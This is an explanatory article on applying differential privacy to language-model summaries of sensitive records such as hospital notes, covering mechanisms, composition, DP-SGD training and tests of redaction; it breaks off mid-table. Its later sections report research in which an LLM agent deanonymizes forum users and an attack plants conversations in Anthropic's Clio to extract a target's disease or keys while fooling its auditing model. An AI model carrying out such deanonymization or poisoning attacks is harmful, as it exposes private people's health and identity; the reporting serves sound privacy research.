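# Differential privacy in language-model summaries of sensitive records

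## What does differential privacy promise about a record?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a computation releases. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistics such as counts and averages. *Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2025) lists Apple, Meta, Google and the US government among DP's current users; the government applied it to the 2020 census. Text is a newer kind of release. Hospitals, companies and AI developers use language models to summarise records about people, and one sentence of a summary can disclose a diagnosis that appears in only one of those records.

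*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) describes differential privacy as a data holder's promise to a person that the use of their data will not affect them, whatever other information anyone has. The data holder, called the trusted curator, may see the raw records. The promise is about the procedure that produces a summary, so nobody can tell from reading one summary whether it is differentially private, just as nobody can tell from one roll whether a die is fair.

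### Three summaries from one hospital

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 discharge notes, the letters doctors write when patients go home, and wants a language model to do three jobs.

The doctor's summary condenses one patient's note for the doctor who treats that patient. The doctor is already allowed to see the whole note, and blurring the drug doses for privacy would endanger the patient. The privacy risk is to other patients. The model may have been trained on their notes, or the hospital may have pasted a few of those notes into the prompt as examples of good style.

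The themes report covers all 10,000 notes and shows managers or the public which complications recur and why people come back. It could leak information about anyone with a note in the collection, and more easily about a patient with a rare condition. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by Google researchers for this kind of job, which summarises large collections of chatbot conversations. Its privacy guarantee applies to each conversation, but covers only the published set of summaries.

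The disguised note is a summary of one patient's note for outsiders, perhaps a research group or a software supplier, who should learn about the case without learning whose it is. Only that patient's data can leak, but everything of interest in the summary comes from it, with no other patients' data to obscure it.

### The definition

Call two datasets neighbouring if they differ in exactly one protected item, which for now means one note. Let M be the randomised procedure that turns notes into a summary. M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

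Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S might be the set of all reports that mention sickle cell disease. The formula limits how much more likely such a report becomes when one more patient's note is added. D and D′ can be swapped, so the same limit applies to how much less likely it becomes. The probabilities come only from the procedure's random choices. The formula doesn't depend on what an attacker knows or how much computing power the attacker has, so the guarantee still holds when new databases and new attacks appear.

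Differential privacy also rules out any procedure without randomness whose output depends on the dataset. If a model always picks its most likely next word, and one extra note changes the text, the probability of the old text falls from 1 to 0, which no reasonable ε and δ allow. Ordinary random sampling from a model is not enough by itself, because someone still has to prove a bound on the ratio.

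The strength of the bound depends exponentially on ε. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to learn whether a certain note was in the data. According to lecture slides from OpenDP, an open-source software project, the attacker's true positive rate is at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. If δ is negligible, Bayes' rule also gives a limit on how far the output can raise a 50% suspicion that the note was in the data.

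| ε | e^ε | Most notes an attacker can detect with 1% false alarms | A 50% suspicion rises at most to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 8 | 2,981 | nearly all | 99.97% |

At ε = 0.1 the attacker does hardly better than by guessing. At ε = 1 the output may give the attacker weak evidence. At ε = 8 the guarantee allows the attacker to be nearly certain, but an attacker who accepts only one false alarm in 100,000 can still detect at most 3% of the notes that are really there. These figures are all upper limits, and a real attacker may achieve far less. Mathematics does not determine which ε is acceptable; Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, called the choice "a social question".

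The second parameter, δ, needs as much care as ε. A procedure that picks one of the 10,000 notes at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, so δ has to be far smaller than one over the number of records. A common choice is 10⁻⁶. Even then, the definition allows a procedure that publishes each note in full with a chance of one in a million, which for this hospital means about a 1% chance that at least one note gets out. Sensible mechanisms do not fail in this way.

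### One note or one patient

Researchers define neighbouring datasets in two ways. Under add/remove, one dataset has an extra note. Under replacement, both have the same number of notes and one note differs. A replacement amounts to a removal followed by an addition, so a procedure with ε = 4 under add/remove may have ε = 8 under replacement. Two systems with a reported ε of 4 can therefore offer different levels of protection if they use different definitions.

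For the disguised note, the guarantee depends almost entirely on which datasets count as neighbours. The dataset is a single note, and its neighbours are all the other notes that could have stood in its place. With ε = 1, a note about a hip operation could be at most 2.7 times as likely to produce a given summary as a note about a birth. No useful summary meets that condition. The curator can narrow the unit of privacy (what the guarantee protects as one item) from the whole note to marked spans of text, such as the name and the dates, but everything outside those spans then has no protection.

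Other curators need a wider unit. A patient who has been in hospital five times might have five notes among the 10,000. If the procedure satisfies ε = 1 for each note, removing one note changes any probability by a factor of at most e, so removing all five changes it by a factor of at most e⁵, about 148. The patient's guarantee is therefore ε = 5. This property is called group privacy, and it gives a group of k records a guarantee of kε. Removing five notes also multiplies δ by about 86, so a δ of 10⁻⁶ per note becomes nearly 10⁻⁴ for the patient, which is close to the δ of the procedure that publishes a random note.

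Real systems can also protect individual records rather than people. Urania, the system from Liu and colleagues, protects each conversation, but a heavy user of the chatbot has many. In *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, Razeghi (2026) points out that Urania's guarantee gives such a user no fixed bound on privacy loss, and proposes a way to set one. The curator adds up everything that a person's records contribute and, if the total exceeds a fixed maximum, scales it down to that maximum. A patient with fifty notes then has the same guarantee as a patient with one. However, the report underweights frequent patients, who may be the ones a hospital wants to understand.

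Readers can thus learn little from ε without the unit, the convention and δ. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a vendor who might guarantee that no one in the database can be re-identified. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), are meant to help organisations think more consistently about such claims.

### Where the randomness comes from

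Most DP systems combine a few simple mechanisms. Each mechanism starts from the sensitivity of a quantity, which is the most that one protected item can change it. For example, the number of notes that mention a fall has sensitivity 1, because one note can change the count by at most 1.

The Laplace mechanism computes the true value and adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails on both sides. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε. If 412 notes mention a fall and ε = 1, the published count is within 3 of the true count 95% of the time. At ε = 0.1 it is within 30, which is still tolerable for falls but useless for a condition that only two patients have. Averages over large groups stay very accurate. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of the average age of 10,000 people, with ages between 0 and 100. The sensitivity is 100/10,000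 = 0.01 years, so at ε = 0.5 the noisy average is within about 0.06 years of the true one with 95% confidence.

Unlike age, length of stay has no natural ceiling, so a single patient who stayed for two years could shift the total by 700 days, and the noise would have to be large enough to hide that. The curator can limit this effect by clipping, which means counting every stay above, say, 30 days as 30 and setting the noise for a sensitivity of 30. Clipping introduces its own error because it lowers the average. For text, clipping can mean capping how many items one record may add. Urania lets each conversation contribute at most five keywords.

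The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from the normal distribution instead. For ε up to 1, a standard deviation of √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × Δ₂/ε is enough, where Δ₂ is sensitivity measured as straight-line distance. This can require less noise than the Laplace mechanism when the curator publishes many numbers at once. Suppose the themes report counts 100 themes and one note could mention all of them. That note could change the counts by a total of 100, which determines the amount of Laplace noise, but the straight-line distance is only √100 = 10. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, each count gets Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 53, against 141 for Laplace noise. The drawback is that the guarantee needs a δ above zero to allow for very extreme outputs, which can be far more probable under one dataset than under its neighbour because normal tails fall off so fast.

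When the output is a choice, the curator cannot simply add noise to it but can use the exponential mechanism. This mechanism scores every candidate on the data and picks candidate h with probability proportional to exp(ε × score(h) / 2Δ), where Δ is the sensitivity of the score. Suppose the hospital wants to name its most common complication from a list of 200, and there are 412 notes for falls and 400 for medication errors. Falls are about 400 times as likely to be picked as medication errors at ε = 1, but less than twice as likely at ε = 0.1. Of the three mechanisms, this one is the most similar to writing, since a language model also repeatedly chooses from a long list of scored candidates.

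### What further releases cost

Once the noisy counts are released, further processing doesn't weaken the guarantee. A language model can turn them into paragraphs, and a press officer can shorten the paragraphs. This post-processing property makes DP practical for text. In both Urania and Razeghi's system, the model that writes the final summary sees only public information and material that a DP mechanism has already released. The property holds only if nobody goes back to the raw records. If the hospital gives the writing model even one original note to make the report more vivid, the guarantee no longer holds for that note.

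Each new query of the same data necessarily adds to the privacy loss. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who receives regular counts of staff in cancer treatment. If the count rises by one on the day a new colleague starts, the employer can infer that the colleague is probably in treatment, which neither count reveals alone. Adding independent noise to each count obscures the difference. But if the curator answers the same question often enough, with fresh noise each time, the average of the answers approaches the true count.

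Composition theorems bound the total privacy loss from several releases. Under basic composition, the total ε for releases from the same data is the sum of their individual εs, and the δs add up in the same way. The Urania guarantee adds three εs, one for grouping the conversations, one for estimating the sizes of the groups and one for choosing keywords. A data holder can fix a total in advance, which is called a privacy budget. If a hospital publishes its themes report monthly at ε = 1, the total after a year is ε = 12 for every note that was in the data throughout.

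For many small releases the sum is too pessimistic. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under D and under D′. Each release keeps this loss between −ε and ε, and basic composition assumes the maximum every time. With Laplace noise, though, in the worst case that Steinke constructs, the maximum occurs in all k releases only if every noise draw falls on the same side, which has a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. On average the loss per release is at most ε²/2, and most of the ups and downs cancel. Advanced composition uses this. For k releases, each ε-DP, the total is

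ε_total = kε²/2 + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)),

for any δ above zero that the curator is willing to accept. Take 100 releases at ε = 0.1. Basic composition gives 10. Advanced composition with δ = 10⁻⁶ gives 5.8, and in terms of e^ε that is a fall from about 22,000 to about 316. (An older, looser version of the formula, still in wide use, gives 6.3.) For small numbers of releases the sum is the better bound: at these settings the advanced formula overtakes it only from the 31st release on. Both calculations suppose that the curator knows how many releases there will be and the ε of each, a supposition that becomes awkward when an agent decides its next step as it goes along.

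Keeping accounts in ε and δ gets clumsy when a system mixes many mechanisms. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proposed a version with a single parameter, zero-concentrated DP or zCDP. A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every order α above 1, the Rényi divergence of order α between its outputs on neighbouring datasets is at most ρα. Rényi divergence is a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions lie. In plainer terms, the privacy loss must behave no worse than a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. The bookkeeping is then simple. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on a quantity of sensitivity Δ costs ρ = Δ²/2σ², an ε-DP release costs at most ε²/2, and the ρs of successive releases add up. At the end the curator converts the total back, for whatever δ the case requires:

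ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

The 100 releases from before have a ρ of 0.005 each, or 0.5 in total, and at δ = 10⁻⁶ the formula gives an ε of 5.8. This agrees with the advanced theorem because Steinke proves that theorem in exactly this way. Values of ρ and ε are not directly comparable. At that δ, a ρ of 0.5 guarantees only an ε of 5.8, which is weaker than an ε of 1. ρ also grows with the square of the group size, so the patient with five notes has 25 times the ρ of a single note.

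### Notes in training and notes in the prompt

A record can reach a language model by two routes, and a guarantee for one route does nothing for the other.

The first route is training. A model can memorise passages from its training records and repeat them to strangers. Fioretto and colleagues describe how the South Korean company Scatter Lab trained a chatbot on people's private messages. The company had tried to remove personal information, but the chatbot still repeated private conversations to its users. DP training limits how much any one training record can affect the model's parameters, usually by clipping gradients and adding noise at every training step, a method called DP-SGD. For the training records, everything the model later writes is post-processing.

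The second route is the prompt. A note that the hospital gives a model to summarise was never part of its training, so even a model with an excellent training guarantee may copy the note word for word. To limit that, the curator needs DP inference, which makes the output satisfy DP for the records in the prompt. DP inference does not protect anything the model memorised in training.

DP training is the sensible choice for the doctor's summary because it protects the other patients whose notes were used to train the model, while still letting the model report the note in the prompt accurately. If the prompt also includes other patients' notes as examples, those notes need separate protection. In the themes report and the disguised note, the records at risk are in the prompt or another input the model uses when writing. If a patient's notes appear in both the training data and the input, the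 patient needs a guarantee for each, and the two privacy losses add up.

### Facts about everyone, and the curator's own access

Dwork gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The study harmed her, but it would have done so equally without her data, so under differential privacy it did not violate her privacy. The themes report could similarly harm patients on a certain blood thinner if it finds that they often come back with bleeding. Some of them might reasonably feel that this distinction doesn't help them much, but a definition strict enough to shield them from such findings would forbid the research altogether.

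Group privacy shows roughly where facts about individuals become facts about a population. With ε = 0.1 per patient, 12 patients on one ward have a joint ε of 1.2, so the report can reveal little about them even as a group. For 3,000 smokers, the joint ε is 300, which is too large to be a meaningful limit, so the report can state the finding about smokers plainly.

DP also does not hide anything from the curator. In the standard arrangement, the hospital sees every note and adds noise only to what it releases. A thief who breaks into its servers or an employee who browses the files sees the notes without any noise, so protecting against them requires encryption and access controls. In an alternative called the local model, each person adds noise to their own data before handing it over. This removes the need to trust a curator, but the noise from thousands of people accumulates and makes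 the results less accurate.

Many hospitals using a language model would rent it from an outside company and send it the notes over the internet. Razeghi's guarantee, like others of its kind, doesn't cover raw text sent to an external service unless that service is part of the trusted curator. Adding noise to the final summary doesn't protect the notes the company has already received.

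## Do redaction and privacy instructions protect records well enough?

The usual alternative to differential privacy is a set of practical safeguards. The data holder removes names and other identifiers, tells the summarising model to leave out personal details, groups similar records before describing them, and has a second model check the result. These safeguards don't require added noise, so the summaries can stay accurate, but there is no proof that they protect people, and finding out how well they do requires experiments.

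### Telling the model to leave out personal details

The easiest safeguard is an instruction in the prompt. *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?* (Hughes, Aletras and Ma, 2025) tested this on hospital records and refugee court cases. The public versions of both collections contain no identifiers, so the researchers invented a name, age, birth date, home town and other details for each person and had GPT-4o write them into the documents. They asked six models for summaries, first with no mention of privacy and then with an instruction to omit names, dates, places, ages and gender. In another variant, the model summarised the document and then anonymised its own summary.

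For three of the models, the table gives the share of summaries with at least one leak and the share of a document's private words that reappear in its summary.

| Model and method | Medical summaries with a leak | Private words leaked | Legal summaries with a leak | Private words leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no instruction | 99.9% | 19.9% | 88.8% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o, told to omit details | 71.5% | 3.0% | 86.2% | 7.8% |
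| GPT-4o, summarise then anonymise | 74.9% | 3.7% | 67.1% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat, no instruction | 99.6% | 13.4% | 86.0% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat, told to omit details | 47.4% | 1.9% | 66.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat, summarise then anonymise | 71.6% | 2.3% | 21.1% | 2.0% |
| Llama 70B, no instruction | 92.3% | 16.1% | 76.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama 70B, told to omit details | 89.7% | 14.2% | 71.0% | 12.9% |
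| Llama 70B, summarise then anonymise | 84.2% | 9.0% | 24.8% | 0.6% |

The instruction removes most of the private words for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat, but many summaries still contain one or two. The second pass works well on court cases, but on medical records it does worse than the plain instruction for two of the three models.

The researchers also fine-tuned the open models on pairs of documents and clean summaries, which gave even less predictable results. After fine-tuning, the smallest Llama model leaked personal information in 0.7% of legal summaries with the plain instruction, but in 97% when it first had to answer questions about the personal details in the text. The pattern reversed on medical records, where the model leaked personal information in 99% of summaries with the plain instruction and 11% with the questions.

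GPT-4o measured these rates using a strict definition, under which a single "she" counts as a leak of gender. When human readers checked 100 documents, each with summaries from the two most private systems, they found personal details from the source in only five cases. However, their question did not list age as a personal detail, while the automatic count included it. The tested models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow the instruction better.

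Still, two doctors did better than the models on the same task. They wrote private summaries of 74 of the medical records, and the only private details they left in were 4% of the gender references. GPT-4o left in 8% of the gender references and 12% of the places, and DeepSeek-Chat left in 2% of the names. At that rate, summaries of 10,000 hospital notes with one name each would include 200 names.

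### Masking identifiers first

A data holder can also redact records before a summarising model receives them. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that marks personal details in text so that other software can mask them. It can run on a laptop, so a hospital could use it before sending notes to an outside company. It looks for eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

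On a general benchmark, the filter finds 98% of the private words. In the model card, OpenAI (2026) also reports a test on synthetic medical consultations and legal questions. There the filter found 79.5% of the private words, and only 41% of what it marked was private by the dataset's definition. These figures are low partly because the dataset, unlike the filter, counts only details about the person asking the question as private. Further training on a tenth of the dataset raised both figures to about 96%. The filter also found 92% of phone numbers when the words just before them announced a phone number, but 32% when the number stood alone.

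The medical records that Hughes and colleagues used contain 61 identifying items on average, so a filter that caught 98% of them would still miss about one per record. OpenAI says Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool" and recommends human review for medical and legal text.

Even a perfect filter of this kind would leave in the diagnosis, the patient's job and the family history, because none of the eight categories covers them. One reader in the summarisation study objected to a summary that named nobody but gave the illnesses of the patient's mother and father, because the reader thought this could make the family easier to recognise.

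### What the remaining details give away

Researchers have known for decades that a few ordinary facts can identify a person. The privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to identify 87% of the US population. Attackers used to need structured data or hours of manual investigation to exploit such facts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can now identify people from ordinary prose.

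Researchers selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links, but kept facts such as employers and interests. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It correctly named 226 (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

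People who link to their own LinkedIn page are probably easier to identify than most. A second test used people whose identities someone had tried to protect. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues gave the agent 33 of these interviews in which the scientists discussed their past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they could not fully verify them.

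In a larger experiment, a chain of models matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. It found 45% of the matches at a setting where 99% of its answers were right, compared with 0.1% for an older method that didn't use language models. When the final model had less time to reason, the chain found 36%. Unlike a differential privacy guarantee, the protection from redaction weakens as attackers get better models, because the published text stays public.

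None of these tests used hospital notes, and a patient's illness is usually less visible online than a programmer's career. However, an attacker may not need the internet to identify a patient. If a disguised summary of one patient's case, written for outsiders, describes a bus driver injured by a falling tree during a storm, the driver's colleagues will recognise the case without a name.

### How Clio hides people in groups

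If the details of one person's story can identify them, a data holder can publish only what many people have in common. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this for conversations with its chatbot Claude. Anthropic's system serves the same purpose as the hospital's themes report.

Clio first has a small model read each conversation and answer a question about it, such as what task the user wants done, with an instruction to omit private information. Clio then converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, groups similar ones with a standard clustering algorithm, and discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. A larger model, also instructed to omit private information, reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description. Finally, an auditing model scores every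 description from 1 (points to an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes any that score below 3. A score of 3 means the text might narrow the field to a few thousand people.

Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy but thought it hard to apply to rich text descriptions. They relied on the layers instead and tested them on 5,000 conversations. The auditing model gave a score of 1 or 2 to about 10% of the raw conversations and to about 1.5% after the first stage. Almost all of the final group descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored lower.

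The auditing model was therefore both one of the safeguards and the measuring tool. It had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but the unsafe examples were harmless descriptions with invented private information added, such as names, addresses and financial details. The test therefore shows mainly that the model can detect personal details that stand out in the text. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledged that private information might get through several stages if the stages' failures were correlated.

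### An attack with planted conversations

An attacker can cause such correlated failures on purpose. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio and gave it 1,000 public chatbot conversations. They then added invented medical chats, one at a time, each mentioning a person's age, gender, symptoms and disease. Their attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, and tries to find out which of 47 diseases the person has.

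The attacker does this by planting conversations meant to be grouped with the target's chat and to steer the group's description towards the private detail. The minimum group size then doesn't protect the target, because the attacker can plant every other conversation in the group.

Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on 100 medical chats with each of four model families inside Clio. A strong language model that knew the same facts about the target guessed the disease correctly 22% of the time without seeing Clio's output. The table's first results column is for an attacker who always answers, using the language model's guess when the attack fails. The other two columns are for a cautious attacker who answers only when a group description reveals a disease.

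| Models inside Clio | Diseases found by an attacker who always answers | Chats in which the cautious attacker answers | Cautious answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

Claude, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts, protected the chats best. Its 34% may seem close to the 22% from guessing, but the average hides what happened to the unlucky 17. For those people the attacker got an answer and could trust it, whereas guesses about the same people were right only 23.5% of the time. (With 17 right answers out of 17, the true precision could still be as low as about 84%.)

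The attack depends on the disease getting past Clio's first stage, which happened in 49% of chats with the small Claude model and 73% with the small Qwen model. Clio's prompts tell the models to remove things like names and addresses, which arguably don't include diseases. So Annamalai and colleagues also tried software access keys, which are random strings that nobody could guess, and recovered 56 out of 100 from the Claude version. The attack was easier in one respect in that test, because the chats asked the assistant to reproduce the key unchanged.

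Larger datasets make the attack much harder because the planted conversations land in the target's group less often. With Claude models, the cautious attacker who knew five symptoms could answer for 26% of targeted chats in a dataset of 1,000, 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000. The last figure represents two chats, and both answers were right. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that size alone doesn't rule out the attack.

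The researchers gave the auditing model 163 group descriptions from which the attacker had learned a disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half the top score of 5. Its explanations mentioned that the descriptions contained no names and that the ages, genders and illnesses were common. That is true, and many people fit such a description. It is dangerous only because the attacker knows it is based on a single real person, which no auditor can learn from the text.

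### Anthropic's reply and the August 2026 audit

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic commented on how feasible it was, acknowledged the general risk, and listed fixes it was exploring, including better filters and restricted access to Clio.

Anthropic (2026) announced in August that it had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside teams design studies with it, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only group descriptions and counts, which Anthropic also published. The company hopes to expand the programme.

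Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes an outside privacy audit of this data. Specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to identify users or otherwise break the protections, but they could not identify anyone. They linked one group to a popular open-source tool because the description echoed the tool's own text. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

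The audit assumed an attacker who works only from published material. Anthropic had considered that an attacker might plant conversations, but judged the effort "far out of proportion to the reward". The company publishes the dates it sampled only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what question the study would address. The planted conversations would then have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough group and pass both automated and human review. Anthropic also thought a dishonest researcher was unlikely to succeed, because its staff run the queries and review the study design.

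Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit left out the most important attackers. Outside researchers and their acquaintances can know a study's design in advance, and published results give them a reason to plant conversations. Annamalai and colleagues think Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert very many conversations into Claude, though malicious actors reportedly do this already. They also think an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one.

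Random sampling is Anthropic's strongest argument. In the experiments the target's chat was always in the dataset, but a real attacker cannot make Anthropic select a particular person's conversation. Human review is a weaker defence because, in a stealthier version of the attack, most descriptions contained no age, gender or symptoms, yet the cautious attacker's answers were still always right. Larger minimum groups would not necessarily stop the attack either, because an attacker can plant more conversations. The Imperial team had no opportunity to plant any, so their result is good evidence only about people who read the published data without tampering with it.

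### Measured leak rates and proven limits

Safeguards such as redaction and privacy instructions prevent a lot of accidental exposure, and an organisation that summarises records without them is careless. But a measured leak rate applies only to the documents, models and attackers in the test, so it can't establish an ε that covers every record and every attacker.

The lack of a limit also matters when a data holder publishes more than once. Anthropic argues that combining several studies would not help an attacker much, since each study draws its own random sample from its own period. This is plausible, but without a privacy budget there is no running total of privacy loss to check it against. Exact counts can reveal hidden categories even within one study. In an example from the same appendix, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. The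 tool hides the remaining category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, group or organisation.

Differential privacy with a large ε also guarantees little. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked Google's Urania, the cautious attacker's precision fell to between 15% and 51% at ε = 25 but returned to 100% at ε = 50 with Qwen models.

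The hospital will need some form of redaction for the disguised note whichever approach it takes, because a person or a filter has to mark the sensitive spans before a privacy guarantee limited to those spans can apply.

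## How is a summarising model trained with differential privacy?

DP training limits what a model can learn from any one record. It leaves the records as they are, whereas redaction changes them before the model sees them. Suppose the hospital wants a model that writes the doctor's summary in the hospital's house style. It fine-tunes (further trains) a general language model on 10,000 discharge notes, each paired with a summary that a doctor wrote.

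The standard method of DP training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). For each note, ordinary training computes a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how every parameter of the model should change to make the doctor's summary a more likely output. A note with unusual content tends to have a large gradient, so it has a large effect on the model. DP-SGD limits the size of each note's gradient and adds random noise to the combined gradients before updating the model.

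### One training step

1. The program draws a batch of notes at random. Each note gets in with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 1 in 10, a batch holds about 1,000 notes.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each note in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the total.
3. It clips each gradient. A gradient longer than a fixed length C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction.
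4. It adds up the clipped gradients.
5. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. It divides the result by the expected batch size and moves the parameters accordingly.

Write θ for the parameters, gᵢ for the gradient of note i, B for the batch size and η for the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move. The update is then

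θ_new = θ_old − (η/B) × [ Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σC·z ],

where the sum runs over the notes in the batch and z holds one independent standard normal number per parameter.

One note can change the sum by at most C, so each step is a Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity C. Software called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. Suppose σ = 4 and training takes 100 steps, with each note used in about ten of them. If every note were used in every step, each step would have ρ = 1/(2 × 4²), or about 0.03, and the total would be ε = 16 at δ = 10⁻⁶. But each note is missing from about nine batches in ten, and an attacker doesn't know which ones. Accounting for this brings ε below 1.5. This lower figure requires each batch to be drawn at random, so it doesn't apply if the program shuffles the notes once and works through them in order.

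The finished model's summaries are post-processing, so they add nothing to the total privacy loss. If the hospital wants to protect patients rather than individual notes, it can sample patients, compute one gradient from all of each patient's notes, and clip that gradient.

### Large batches, many records, few parameters

In the example, the noise in each entry of the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of 4C/1,000, or 0.004C. Each error is small, but a model with a billion parameters gets a billion of them at every step. Together they form a vector about 126C long, while the averaged gradient without noise can't be longer than C.

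One remedy is to train fewer parameters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it. With a million trainable parameters, the noise vector in the example shrinks from 126C to 4C. LoRA is less necessary than this calculation suggests, though, probably because most of the noise points in directions that hardly affect the output. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise US bills, using both full training and LoRA. On a 0–100 scale of word overlap with a reference summary, full training scored 49.3 without DP and 48.3 at ε = 2, while LoRA scored 49.1 and 48.7.

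Batch size matters more than in ordinary training. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tracks the noise-batch ratio, which is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the batch size, and treats it as the main influence on how well a model of a given size learns in a given number of steps. A larger batch spreads the noise over more notes, but it also uses each note more often, so σ has to rise. A slight rise is enough when σ is small, so the ratio falls, but when σ is well above 1, doubling the batch requires nearly doubling σ, and the gain comes only from needing fewer steps.

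More records help in either case. A hospital network with 100,000 notes could draw batches of 10,000, keep σ and the number of steps the same, and reach the same ε with a tenth of the noise in each averaged gradient. A small clinic has too few notes to do this, even if it rents more computing power.

### How fine-tuning became workable

DP-SGD is older than today's language models, and for years it worked poorly with them. According to *Differentially Private Language Models for Secure Data Sharing* (2022), BERT, an early language model, classified text well under DP-SGD only when ε was 100 or more, which guarantees almost no privacy. Two papers from late 2021, both published in 2022, changed this.

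The first, by Xuechen Li and colleagues, reduced memory use. A thousand separate gradients for a billion-parameter model contain a trillion numbers. But clipping requires only the length of each gradient, which a program can compute for most layers from two smaller matrices without building the gradient. The program then scales down each note's error score by the factor needed to clip its gradient, adds up the scores, and runs the gradient calculation again on the total. The survey *Differentially Private Natural Language Models* (2023) reports that this brings memory use close to that of ordinary training but takes some extra time.

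The other paper was Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021), *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*. It adapted LoRA and similar methods to DP and found that larger models suffer less. On a task that turns tables into sentences, four sizes of GPT-2 scored 38.5, 42.0, 43.1 and 43.8 at ε = 6.8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, from the smallest to the largest, against 48.1 without DP. (The score is BLEU, another measure of overlap with a reference text.)

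Since then researchers have moved to bigger models and longer texts. In *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping*, He, Li and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The model was too big for one processor, so they clipped the part of the gradient on each processor separately. Long documents are also a problem because the memory that Li's shortcut needs grows with the square of the text's length. Ullah and colleagues instead estimate the gradient's length from random projections, which cut peak memory for the largest layer by 39% on texts of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). If an estimate is too low, a gradient longer than C can get through, so the method needs slightly more noise. In their strictest test, at ε = 0.7, it needed a σ of 4.35 rather than 4.07.

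Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes JAX-Privacy, a free library with a worked example for fine-tuning Google's Gemma models to summarise dialogues.

### Scores on summarisation

Few researchers have tested DP training on summarisation itself. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Model Initialization and Self-Distillation* (Ngong, Near and Mireshghallah, 2025) uses news articles and biomedical papers, and *Private Meeting Summarization Without Performance Loss* (Lee and Søgaard, 2023) uses meeting transcripts. The table lists their results alongside those of He and colleagues on chat dialogues and Ullah and colleagues on bills. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with or without gaps. The protected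 unit is one text with its summary.

| Model | Texts (number for training) | Score | Without DP | With DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-xl, LoRA | Chat dialogues (14,732) | ROUGE-1 | 46.2 | 35.4 at ε = 4; 30.0 at ε = 1; 8.0 at ε = 0.25 |
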